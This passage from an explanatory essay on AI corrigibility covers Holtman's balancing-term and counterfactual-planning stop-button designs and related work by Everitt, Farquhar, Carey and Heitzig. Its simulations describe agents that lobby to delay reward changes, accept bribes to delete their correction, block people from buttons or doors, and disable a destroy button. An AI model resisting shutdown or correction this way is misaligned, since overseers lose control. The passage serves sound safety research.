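An indifferent agent has no preference for leaving the button alone, so even a small gain could lead it to interfere. The paperclip agent leaves the button alone because interfering would mean ten fewer paperclips. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could press or disable the button at step 3, which changed the number of cars it built in that step. The agent interfered when this raised output by 1%, didn't interfere when it lowered output by 1%, and had no preference when output stayed the same.

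Compensation calculated after the change can also leave the agent with a motive to avoid the change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version of utility indifference that sets a system's compensation by what it would expect once it has reached the state in which the button is pressed. The system may then avoid that state if its prospects there are worse. Holtman's balancing term has the same problem, and in his second car-factory simulation the agent sometimes lobbied for this reason. Holtman says that S2 suppresses the incentive to manipulate people, but not always fully.

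### The first car-factory simulation

Holtman's first simulation of the input terminal shows how the balancing term counters one kind of interference, lobbying by the agent. The car factory runs for 25 steps. The reward function uploaded at the start gives 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. People then come to prefer electric cars. Unless the agent lobbies them, they upload a new function after its sixth action. The new function gives −2 for a petrol car and still gives 1 for an electric car.

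In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to delay the upload. Holtman ran the simulation with eight levels of lobbying power, from 0 to 5. The level is the number of steps that one lobbying action delays the upload. An extra step under the old function gives the agent a reward of 20, compared with 10 under the new one, and lobbying reduces its reward by 2 because it builds one fewer petrol car.

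Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied at every power above 0. At 0.2 it lobbied once, and the upload came one step late. At 2 and 5 people never uploaded the new function, and at 5 the agent needed to lobby only about once every five steps to prevent it. With the balancing term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps at all eight power levels, received the new function and built electric cars from then on.

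The simulation shows how readily the uncompensated agent interferes, and it tests the definitions and the code. It isn't independent evidence for the theorem, because S1 guarantees the simulated result. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, whereas a real agent would have to estimate Vₚ and Vᵢ.

The compensation still works when these estimates are wrong, as long as it uses the same estimates as the agent's planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require designers to calculate it in the agent's model of the world if that model differs from the true one. Suppose the paperclip agent wrongly expects its ordinary value from the next step onward to be 150, and the designers set the compensation at the correct figure of 100. The agent then values allowing a press at 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 and blocking it at 0.9 × 150 = 135, so it blocks the press. If the compensation uses the agent's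 mistaken figure instead, the agent values allowing the press at 10 + 0.9 × 150 = 145 and allows it.

### Would the agent keep the balancing term?

The proofs of S1 and S2 treat the container reward function as fixed, but a capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered their compensation unstable because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggested making it more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function.

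Holtman reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a model in which the agent's reward function is part of the world and its actions can change it. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, even a plan that would replace that function. Suppose the paperclip agent could delete the balancing term one step before people plan to press the button. After deleting it, the agent would block the press. By its current container reward function, blocking the press is worth 90 and allowing it is worth 100, so the agent keeps the term. By protecting its own goal, the agent also preserves people's ability to change the uploaded reward function.

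The agent has this motive only if the rewrite would change its behaviour. In one simulation, its normal reward function gave 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car, and the agent could change the reward for electric cars without penalty. It was indifferent to changes that kept that reward at 1.5 or less, since it would still have built petrol cars, but it avoided raising the reward to 2 or more.

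The agent also has a reason to protect the stop reward function, although this is less obvious because the balancing term compensates it for being stopped. Suppose this function gives 0 for a step at rest and −5 for a step with the presses running. If the agent has corrupted its copy and keeps running after a press, it earns −50 by the original function. The balancing term is still 100 − 0, because it subtracts what an agent with an *intact* stop reward function would earn. The total is 50 instead of 100, so the agent loses 50 by corrupting the function. The balancing term does cancel losses from damage to the outside world. If the agent builds machines that nobody can stop, even an agent with an intact function would earn less after a press, so the term subtracts less. The problem of the construction machinery therefore remains.

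Holtman's proof that the agent protects its stop reward function compares two actions that differ only in whether they alter the function. It assumes that the button has some chance of being pressed and that the altered agent would still meet the design's conditions. The proof covers an agent with a stop button. Holtman's later work on the input terminal relies on this proof but does not extend it to arbitrary uploads.

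The more general proof that this agent is corrigible assumes that, in every situation, at least one of its best actions leaves its reward function untouched. It also assumes that nothing in the world responds to which reward function is in the core, but a revised version of the correction in the same paper doesn't need this second assumption. The first is harder to give up. Holtman gives the example of a world where a weasel gets into the core and chews the wiring whatever the agent does, and no agent can be corrigible there.

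A bribe can also make the assumption fail. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. Since a petrol car was worth 2, this raised the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, so the agent refused 5,004 but accepted 5,006. A larger penalty would raise the bribe needed further, but the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. The agent would also be easier to blackmail, and would hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

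## Planning as if the reward function will never change

An agent with the balancing term acts as if it will always use its current reward function, because the container reward function compensates it whenever that function changes. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman gets the same behaviour without compensation by building the assumption into the model the agent uses for planning. The agent learns how the real world works, finds the best action in a deliberately altered copy of it, and then takes that action in the real world.

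### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman defines each agent with two diagrams, in which circles stand for observable quantities and arrows run from causes to effects. He introduces the method with a game in which the player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The first diagram has a circle for each die and an arrow from each to a third circle, the score. The second diagram is the same except that the red die has a six on every face. Anyone can use the second diagram to correctly calculate scores in a world that doesn't exist.

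One diagram shows the *learning world*, which an agent with an input terminal acts in and learns from. For each time step, the diagram has one circle for the terminal's signal, i, one for the rest of the world, x, and one for the agent's action. The agent also keeps records of how x and i have changed after each action. These records can start empty or contain data from earlier runs, including simulator runs.

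A learning system turns the records into a predictor, L, which estimates how likely each next state is, given the current state and an action. Holtman calls the learning system reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to the world's true probabilities. This standard doesn't depend on reward, so a system that predicts the factory accurately could meet it even if the agent never made a paperclip.

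The other diagram shows the *planning world*, which exists only inside the compute core. Squares mark the agent's decisions and diamonds mark its rewards. At every step, the core builds a new planning world that starts from the current state and runs forward according to L. The core looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards in the planning world, and the agent takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

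A *counterfactual planner* plans in a planning world that its designer has deliberately made inaccurate, whereas ITF, the unsafe agent that entered its own reward function, uses the most accurate one it can build. For example, an agent might run indefinitely but plan in a world that ends after a fixed number of steps. It would never start a project whose benefits came only after that, so people could foresee its plans more easily. The paperclip agent would never overhaul its machines if its planning world ended after eight steps or fewer, because the extra output in that time wouldn't make up for the step lost to the overhaul.

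### Paths to value

In ITF's planning world, an arrow runs from each step's signal to that step's reward, because the container reward function applies whatever function is arriving. If the agent considers entering a new function, its decision affects the next signal, which affects the next reward. Holtman calls such a chain, from a decision through a variable to a reward, a *path to value*.

He defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if, in the planning world, replacing the variable with anything at all, such as a coin toss or a constant, never changes the highest reward the agent can expect. An agent is always indifferent to a variable that its decisions can affect but that has no path to value, because changing the variable can't change any reward. An agent can also be indifferent to a variable that does have a path to value. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward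 Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can only rule out a motive, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect may be zero.

The safer agent is called ITC, for "counterfactual input terminal". Holtman builds it by making two changes to ITF's planning world. He reroutes the arrows so that every reward depends on today's signal, i₀, and he removes the arrows from the signals to the agent's decisions. The planned reward at step t changes from iₜ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) to

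i₀(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

People can still press the stop button in this planning world, and pressing it still changes the signal, but the change doesn't affect any reward. The agent can't influence i₀, because that signal arrived before the agent made its decision.

The agent therefore gains nothing by entering the function that gives 10^10000 per step. It would make no paperclips in the current step, and its reward in later steps of the planning world would still depend on paperclips. Entering the function is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, while making paperclips is worth 100.

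The choices at the stop button are also the same as with the balancing term. If someone plans to press the button, allowing the press is worth 100 to the agent and blocking it is worth 90. If nobody plans to, leaving the button alone is worth 100 and pressing it itself is worth 90. But ITC doesn't require calculating the value of the stop reward function.

When someone presses the button, the stop reward function becomes the agent's current reward function. The agent then plans as if this function will score every future step, so it comes to rest. Its earlier assumption that the old function would never change was false, but it now makes the same assumption about the new one.

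### Why the two agents behave alike

Property S1 had to be proved by induction for the balancing-term agent. ITC has the property by definition, because the present reward function never changes in its planning world. Holtman therefore states that the two designs produce exactly the same behaviour in the compute core.

Holtman prefers ITC because people can inspect it more easily. A reader can check it by tracing the arrows from the decisions and seeing that none of them reaches a reward through a future signal. Checking the balancing term, which he describes as occasionally creating extra virtual worlds inside the core, requires following two value calculations and seeing that they cancel.

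In his 2020 paper, Holtman tried to show the balancing-term agent in a single diagram. The diagram was accurate, but it fit the unsafe agent without the term equally well, so it did not show what made the balancing-term agent safe. Dropping the balancing term and using two diagrams solved this problem.

The designer can also simplify ITC by leaving future signals out of the planning world, since they don't affect the planned rewards. The agent then no longer has to learn how the signal changes. Holtman had already noted, without proof, that the balancing-term agent would behave the same if it predicted that the signal would never change.

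The method works for other variables too. A designer draws an accurate planning world, finds every path to value that runs through the variable, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path is left. Holtman observes that deleting all the rewards would always remove these paths, but the agent would then have no goal. The difficulty is to remove them and still have an agent that does useful work.

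Because ITC behaves like the balancing-term agent, it also has that agent's faults, including the lobbying in the second car-factory simulation.

### A stop that switches the agent to doing nothing

Holtman uses the same method for his other stop button, which switches the agent from "go" mode to "stop" mode instead of sending a reward function. Once in stop mode, the agent takes a null action at every step and never returns to go mode.

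The planning world has no modes. People can press the button there, but the planned agent keeps making paperclips afterwards, so it has no direct incentive to interfere with the button.

Two automatic triggers can also put the agent into stop mode. One is a time limit, which stops the agent after a set number of steps. It is a safeguard in case the people responsible for the agent can no longer press the button, for instance because they are incapacitated.

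The other trigger is a ceiling on the total reward the agent expects in its planning world. It guards against an *intelligence explosion*, in which an agent becomes more capable so quickly that people can't react in time. Suppose the factory's ceiling is 500, and the agent works out how to rebuild the factory in one step to make sixty paperclips a step from then on. The expected total rises from 100 to 0.9 × 600 = 540, so the agent stops before rebuilding anything.

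Researchers often treat expected reward as a measure of an agent's intelligence. Holtman follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell in treating the ability to achieve goals as power, whether it comes from intelligence, resources or something else. The ceiling would therefore also stop an agent that had gained control of a hundred more factories without becoming more intelligent.

The agent plans as if these triggers didn't exist, so it has no direct incentive to stay just below the ceiling or tamper with the clock. An agent that took the triggers into account would have reason to do so.

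However, the ceiling depends on the agent's own forecast, so an agent that underestimates what it can do may pass the limit without stopping. The ceiling is also measured in the units of the reward function, so if the designers combined it with an input terminal, they would have to adjust it with each upload. For example, if somebody uploaded a function that gave ten points per paperclip instead of one, the expected total would rise from 100 to 1,000 and the agent would stop, although it was no more powerful than before.

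A null action means people don't have to write a stop reward function, but it may be a poor response if the agent is lowering a heavy load. Holtman suggests a more advanced version could follow a shutdown policy prepared in advance.

### Would a rational agent see through the fiction?

One objection is that an agent that wants paperclips will, once it is intelligent enough, want to remove the stop mechanism because it stands in the way. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises paperclips. The agent in the learning world takes the action that the planning world yields. One could describe it as a perfectly rational maximiser of a different reward function, which gives 1 point whenever it takes exactly the action its design prescribes and 0 otherwise.

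Holtman acknowledges that such a function can make any behaviour rational, so this part of the reply can't show that the agent is safe, only that calling an agent irrational means little without specifying the reward function used to judge it. The agent's design is a better reason for confidence. A more intelligent agent predicts more accurately and finds better plans, but it still plans for the altered world, because the designer fixed the arrows that connect signals to rewards.

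The agent might still learn about its own policy, including its habit of resting after a press, if a second learning system modeled that policy from records of what the agent did in each state. Holtman's designs never use such a model to build the planning world.

A similar problem could come from the predictor, though. Suppose the factory has stood idle after every press so far because the agent chose to rest. An accurate predictor attributes the idleness to that choice, but a faulty one that predicts an idle factory after any press, whatever the agent does, would fit the records equally well. In a planning world built on the faulty predictor, allowing a press is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 90, so the agent blocks it.

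Holtman expects a learning system to avoid predictors that ignore the agent's actions if the system favours simpler predictors and the agent sometimes acts at random. Random actions show what happens when the agent departs from its usual behaviour, but they are awkward in this case because people would have to let a stopped agent run its machines. Records from a simulator could supply the missing examples more safely.

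### Not telling the agent about the button

An agent that keeps learning will probably find out about its stop button even if nobody tells it, for example by watching somebody press one on another machine. If it plans like ITF, it may start blocking the button as soon as it understands what the button does. To prevent this, people would have to find and delete everything in the learned model related to the button, and the agent could relearn it all from its next observations.

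ITC works even if it knows where the button is and correctly predicts that somebody will press it in three steps' time. The design changes only how the planning world calculates rewards, so the designer doesn't need to find the button inside the predictor, which may be far too complex for people to read. Knowing about the button can even be useful. If the uploaded reward function penalises collisions, an agent that expects somebody to walk to the button can keep its forklifts out of the way.

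### What the false assumption costs

Another objection is that an agent must know the truth to act well. This has some force against ITC's assumption about future rewards, but not against its predictions about the factory, which can be as accurate as any other agent's. Suppose people will press the stop button at the end of the current step, and the agent could use that step to overhaul its machines. It expects 108 from the overhaul and 100 from making paperclips, so it chooses the overhaul. When people press the button, the agent has given up ten paperclips for an improvement it will never use.

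Holtman found the same behaviour when he simulated the balancing-term agent in the car factory. The agent had one chance to spend a step building new equipment that would raise its output from ten petrol cars a step to sixteen. As in the first simulation, people would upload the electric-car function after the agent's sixth action. Given the chance at the sixth step, the agent built the equipment and never used it. An agent without the balancing term and with little lobbying power did not build the equipment, because the extra output before the upload couldn't make up for the step spent building it.

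The assumption can also lead the agent to neglect things it will need later. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars would break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent spent step 3 on maintenance. The agent was still using the petrol-car function at step 3, so it skipped the maintenance. After the upload, it built electric cars for three steps until the equipment broke, and then the agent could do nothing more. The agent without the balancing term did the maintenance.

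Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and argues that organisations choose it deliberately. Civil servants may know that a subsidy for solar panels is failing and will soon end, but they keep processing applications under the current rules until the policy changes. Companies often tell a project team to plan as if nobody will cancel the project or change its goals. The team then has no reason to spend its budget on lobbying senior managers, which leaves the managers in control.

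The comparison is persuasive for a rare emergency stop, because an agent that doesn't fight the button is worth an occasional wasted investment. The waste is greater if people often upload new functions, because the agent prepares for none of them. People can reduce it by having the uploaded function itself reward some kinds of preparation.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Other researchers had already proposed that an agent score the future by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described an agent that could rewrite any part of its own program, including its reward function. They call the idea *current-reward-function optimisation* and show that its effect on an emergency stop depends on what the agent assumes about its own later actions.

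Suppose the paperclip agent scores every future step by how many paperclips are made, but correctly predicts that it will rest after the button is pressed. It wouldn't enter the 10^10000 function itself, because it would then have no reason to make more paperclips. But it would also stop people from changing its function with the button, because the factory would then make no more paperclips.

ITC avoids the problem because its planning world is built on two false assumptions: that today's reward function will score all future steps, and that the agent will use that function to choose all its future actions.

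Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function it starts with favours rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain squares. They compare three agents:

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
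| Scores each step by the function in force at that step | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Scores all steps by today's function and predicts that its later actions will follow later functions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores all steps by today's function and assumes that its later actions will follow it too | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

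The last agent plans the same way as ITC. It has no motive to influence the reward function as long as two conditions hold. Rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force later, and the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example of how the second condition could fail. If others can see the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

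Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that predicts the effects of a changed reward function will protect the function from accidents, while one that ignores those effects will let people change it. For an emergency stop, letting people change the function matters more.

### Ignoring effects that pass through a protected variable

The same approach can protect things other than a reward function. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply it to *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which counts all of an action's effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

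The designer calculates this objective by giving the delicate variable the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating that value by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or keeping the variable at its present value. They classify current-reward-function optimisation as a case of the last method. ITC also keeps the terminal's signal at its present value when it calculates rewards.

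In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The researchers then trained an agent whose objective treated the person as still blocking the short path, whatever the agent did. Pushing gained it nothing, so it took the long path.

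The agent still responded to changes it hadn't sought. When the experimenters gave it a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Similarly, ITC doesn't try to bring about a press of the stop button, but it responds once a press has changed the signal.

A designer generally can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment when they extend over more than one step, because that would require observing the value the delicate variable would have taken after a different action. Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer can calculate the effects in a simulation, and a planning world is such a simulation.

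An agent with no motive to influence a variable can still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested this with simulated users who became more interested in whatever articles a recommendation system showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly but didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations caused some.

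They point out that earlier proposals of this kind also implicitly depend on stability, and that nobody has a general way to prove it. For the paperclip agent, stability would mean that ordinary work in the factory is unlikely to damage the stop button or its wiring. ITC has no direct incentive to cut the cable between the button and the core, but it also has none to avoid hitting the cable with a forklift.

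## What the stop reward function should ask for, and what must still work

Neither an agent with the balancing term nor ITC weighs the stop against its ordinary work, so the designers no longer have to keep the reward for resting between 8.9 and 11.1 points a step. They could double every number in the stop reward function, or add 1,000 to each, and the agent would behave the same before and after the press. Only the way the function ranks courses of action matters. By property S1, the agent pursues that function after the press as thoroughly as it used to pursue paperclips.

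An agent sometimes has to keep acting in order to stop safely. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a "big red button" that ends a harmful sequence of actions and leads the agent into a safer situation. Suppose the factory softens its wire in a gas furnace, and someone presses the stop button while the furnace is at full heat. To shut the furnace down safely, the agent has to close the gas valve and then run a cooling pump for four steps. Without the pump, the furnace stays dangerously hot for twelve steps and may start a fire.

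### Candidate functions and a hot furnace

The simplest stop reward function gives 0 for everything. Every action is then equally good, so the agent has no reason to make paperclips and no reason to stop making them. It might close the gas valve, leave it open or drive a forklift through a wall. Holtman defines his agent as picking one of the best actions and leaves open which one. For one of his proofs he suggests a tie-breaking rule, such as picking the shortest sequence of commands. An agent with that rule would probably send no commands and leave the furnace burning. It would then have stopped because of the tie-breaking rule, with no help from the reward function.

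Suppose instead that the function gives 1 point for every step in which all the machines are off. The agent closes the gas valve and switches off the presses, but it also leaves the cooling pump off, because running it would lose a point at each step. Later, it may defend its idle factory. If it expects an engineer to restart the furnace by hand in the next step and leave it running, staying at rest is worth 1. Using a forklift to block the control-room door is worth 0 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the next step onward, so the agent blocks the door. It wouldn't resist an upload, since it plans as if the stop reward function will never change. But the function doesn't specify who may switch the machines back on. (This agent seeks to be off only after a press, unlike the agents that Goldstein (2024) proposes in *Shutdown seeking AI*.)

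A penalty of 1 point per step for each moving machine makes the agent halt the presses and forklifts at once. But the agent leaves the furnace burning, because the burner has no moving parts and closing the gas valve would lose the agent a point. Holtman suggests measuring the speed of certain kinds of energy conversion as well as motion. The agent would then close the valve, because the burner turns gas into heat, but it would still leave the pump off.

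Holtman would apply these measurements only to the parts of the world that the agent owns, and that boundary can be hard to draw. In his example, a car-factory agent sets up and subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into the agent's cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another one with their own money. Holtman thinks human property rights might be a good starting point for drawing the boundary.

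A designer could also reward the agent for completing a listed procedure. In the simplest version of their model, Soares and colleagues assume the programmers have already marked which final actions count as shutting down. Those actions get a high score and all others a low one. Their model ends with the final action, but the factory's shutdown takes several steps and the agent keeps acting afterwards. Suppose the stop reward function gives 100 points, once, when the gas valve is closed, the furnace is below 100 °C and the forklifts are parked. Cooling the furnace with the pump earns the reward in the fourth step, when it is worth 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 points. Flooding it with cold water earns the full 100 points in the first step, so the agent floods the furnace and cracks its lining.

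If the designer also requires the agent to use the pump, and the pump is broken, the agent can't complete the list. It then gets 0 whatever it does, so every action is again equally good. Every action is also equally good after a successful shutdown, because the function doesn't reward or penalize anything the agent does once it has collected its 100 points.

A more careful function might subtract 10 points for each step in which gas is burning, 5 for each step in which the furnace is hot and uncooled, and 1 for each moving machine. Closing the valve and running the pump for four steps would score about −4.4, while closing the valve without running the pump would score about −37, so the agent would cool the furnace properly. The agent would still have a reason to keep the engineer out. It would also leave a forklift holding a load above a walkway, because lowering the load would incur the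 penalty for movement.

People can fix each of these gaps once they notice it, and they can look for gaps in a simulator before anyone needs the button. If the damage develops slowly enough, they can also upload a corrected function after someone presses the button. But they can't be sure the list of hazards is complete, and the agent has no reason to avoid a hazard that the function leaves out.

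### Four ways to stop

A stop reward function requires more of the agent than the other ways of stopping it. The table compares four of these methods in the factory when the furnace is hot and a forklift is carrying a load.

| Way of stopping | What must still work | What happens in mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | The switch and its wiring | The presses and the cooling pump stop. The gas burns on unless a spring closes the valve, and machines with batteries keep going. |
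| Null action | The button's signal and the part of the core that switches to stop mode | The machines get no more commands. The furnace's own thermostat may keep it hot, and the load stays in the air. |
| Fixed shutdown routine | The signal, the stored routine, and the sensors and machines it uses | The routine lowers the load, closes the valve and runs the pump. If the pump is broken, the routine has no substitute unless somebody wrote one in. |
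| Stop reward function | The terminal, the core, the agent's predictions, and the sensors and machines it needs | The agent can find another way to cool the furnace, such as a fire hose, but it can also exploit any gap in the function. |

Engineers face the same choice with ordinary machines. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, such as motors, that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on afterwards. A controlled stop can be quicker than cutting the power, because a motor can brake a heavy flywheel that would otherwise coast for minutes.

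ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. Neither a fixed routine nor a stop reward function meets this standard on its own, because each leaves the presses and forklifts with power. Either could become part of a category 1 stop if a separate device cut the power to the machines once they had come to rest. The agent's compute core could stay on, since the categories concern the power that moves the machines. The null action fits none of the three categories well, because the machines keep their power and nothing brings them to a controlled stop.

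ISO 13850 also requires that releasing the button not restart the machine by itself. For an input terminal, this would mean continuing to send the stop reward function until somebody deliberately uploads another one.

The choice between a stop reward function and a power switch depends on what is likely to fail. If the compute core is faulty, a stop reward function may do nothing, but a power switch will still work. If the core is sound and the factory is in an unusual state, an agent that can plan its own shutdown will probably do less damage than a power cut. Holtman recommends giving any potentially powerful agent several safety mechanisms, so that they are unlikely to all fail at once. The prepared shutdown policy he suggests for his null-action agent could also handle some unusual states, because a policy, unlike a fixed list of commands, can specify a different action for each state,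 such as using the fire hose when the pump is broken.

### Equipment that only a stop needs

A good stop reward function is of little use if the cooling pump has rusted by the time someone presses the button. Holtman's agent has no reason to prevent the rust, because the bureaucratic blindness that made it skip maintenance on its electric-car equipment also applies to the pump.

The agent also passes up improvements that would help only after a press. In Holtman's 2019 version of the car factory, it had one chance, at step 3, to build equipment that would raise its output of electric cars above ten a step. It declined when the equipment would raise output to 15 or 20, but accepted at 25, because 25 electric cars at 1 point each were worth more than ten petrol cars at 2 points each even before the press.

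The cooling pump doesn't help make paperclips, so the paperclip agent won't give up even one paperclip to maintain it. In one of Holtman's simulations, an agent could have saved its electric-car equipment by building one fewer petrol car, but it didn't. The paperclip agent might even take the pump apart if the pieces helped it make one more paperclip. Holtman lists this among the known ways such a design can fail. An agent may specialise too far and dismantle whatever isn't useful under its present reward function. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise note that utility indifference doesn't give an agent a reason to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown.

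The balancing term cancels the loss, as it did with the construction machinery. With the careful stop reward function, a stop is worth −4.4 if the pump works and −37 if it doesn't. The compensation is 104.4 in the first case and 137 in the second, so the agent's total is 100 in both.

### A penalty for losing the ability to stop

Holtman's remedy is to add a penalty to the reward function that the agent uses for ordinary work. In the maintenance simulation, the new function is

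R(x, x′) if Vₑ ≥ 5

R(x, x′) − 10,000 if Vₑ < 5

R is the original petrol-car function, and Vₑ is the value the agent would have from the present state if it used the electric-car function. Vₑ stays above 5 while the equipment works. Once the equipment breaks, Vₑ falls to 0 and the agent loses 10,000 points at every step.

The agent will never receive this penalty, because the equipment is due to break at step 10 and people will replace the petrol-car function after step 6. But the agent plans as if it will use that function for ever, so it expects the penalty. The same assumption led it to neglect the equipment when there was no penalty. At step 3 the first penalty is seven steps away, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it counts as 10,000 × 0.9⁷, or about 4,800 points. Maintenance takes one step, in which the agent would otherwise have built ten petrol cars for 20 points. In the simulation,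 the agent did the maintenance at step 3, went back to petrol cars until the upload, and then built electric cars to the end of the run.

Holtman had introduced an earlier version of this penalty for the stop button. He also added a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues, that the agent must maintain the sensors and equipment it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. He argues that the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby, because the penalty's effect on the agent's total reward doesn't depend on when people press the button.

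In the paperclip factory, the designers could subtract 10,000 points whenever the value of the stop reward function falls below −10. A stop is worth −4.4 with a working pump and −37 without one, so the agent would look after the pump. It would also avoid other states from which it couldn't shut down well, such as having the furnace hotter than the pump can handle.

The penalty protects only what the stop reward function measures. If the function only penalises motion, a factory with a broken pump and a burning furnace can still get a perfect score of 0, and the penalty won't apply. The threshold also sets a low standard. In the car factory, an agent that could build only one electric car a step, instead of ten, would still have a Vₑ of almost 10 if the factory ran for long enough, so it would avoid the penalty.

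A large penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the pump could break beyond repair, and the paperclip agent would then lose 10,000 points at every step from the next one onward. Those losses would be worth −90,000 now, while a step of maintenance means making only ten fewer paperclips. The agent would therefore stop production for a step to avoid a risk of just over 1 in 9,000 of ruining the pump. If every step of production carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruining it, and a step of maintenance carried none, the agent would never make another paperclip. A smaller penalty would avoid this, but it would also protect the pump less reliably. People can adjust the penalty through the terminal because it is part of the uploaded reward function.

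A penalty tied to the stop doesn't preserve abilities people might later want for other work. Holtman suggests adding a term for each of many possible reward functions, covering a wide range of products or activities. A car factory might then keep its machines flexible enough to switch to making paperclips. He compares this with work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who penalise an agent for changes in its ability to pursue other goals, including randomly generated ones. They want to prevent irreversible damage to the agent's surroundings, while Holtman wants to keep the agent's own sensors and machines usable.

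The designers may not need the agent's help with some equipment. A spring that closes the gas valve when the power fails needs no commands, and people could maintain the cooling pump themselves. The agent would still need a reason not to take the spring or the pump for parts.

The condition of this equipment can also affect whether anyone presses the button, since people may let the agent carry on if stopping it would set the factory on fire. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could obey every request to shut down and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They therefore require the agent to be *cautious*, which means that shutting it down must never leave people worse off, on average, than a chosen neutral level. Holtman's penalty has a similar purpose but uses the stop reward function to evaluate the shutdown, whereas Carey and Everitt evaluate it by what the people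 value. Their standard is better, but much harder to calculate.

### Which kinds of stop an agent will accept

An agent that accepts one kind of stop may resist another. ITC accepts a change of signal because future signals don't affect the rewards in its planning world. A power cut does affect those rewards, because the presses make no paperclips without power. Suppose someone is about to push a button that sends the stop reward function and also cuts the power to the presses. Letting them push it is worth 10 to the agent, from the paperclips it makes in the current step, and blocking them is worth 90. The agent blocks them, although it would have let them push a button that only sent the stop reward function.

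This complicates the category 1 stop. If a relay cuts the power only after the machines have come to rest, the agent has no reason to block the button, because in its planning world it keeps the presses running after the button is pressed and the relay never trips. But that relay doesn't protect against an agent that fails to stop the machines. A timer that cuts the power ten minutes after the button is pressed would protect against that, but it would again give the agent a reason to block the button. The designers could delete the power cut from the planning world, but they would first have to find it among the agent's learned predictions, which ITC's design otherwise lets them avoid.

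How long a stop lasts can also matter. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an agent that tries to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure power in bits, so a person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits. The agent favours actions that keep people's power high over the long term, with extra weight on those who have the least. It doesn't try to find out which goal a person has.

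In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, such an agent helps a single person and controls whether two buttons work. One button pauses the agent and can later restart it, while the other destroys it. The person has 100 bits of power while the agent is active and 90 when it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one bit, because it gives the person another choice. Heitzig and Potham show that, for most settings of the model, the agent enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

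A working pause button adds one bit at every step, and a pause takes away ten, so the button is worth having if pauses are rare. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance that the person will pause the agent must be below about 1 in 11 per step. The destroy button also adds one bit, but using it permanently removes the agent's help. By Heitzig and Potham's formulas, if the person pauses the agent in one step out of twenty, the agent leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that the person will use it is below roughly 1 in 1,000 per step.

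This agent fails the second requirement from Soares and colleagues because it sometimes has an incentive to prevent a press. It is also least reliable when people most need the button. If people came to depend on the agent more, so that pausing it would take away 20 bits instead of 10, the limit would fall from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 25. If the agent is almost certain that people will pause it, perhaps because they have noticed a serious fault, it will usually disable both buttons.

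## How the agent's dealings with people can bring resistance back

ITC gains nothing from a change in the terminal's signal, but it can still gain by interfering with the terminal if this changes how people behave. People affect how many paperclips it can make, and its planning world includes predictions of what they will do if someone threatens them, ignores them or tells them something. An uploaded reward function that gave points for keeping people away from the button would be the most obvious source of a motive to interfere, but an ordinary goal can also create one.

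### Threats that work better without a stop button

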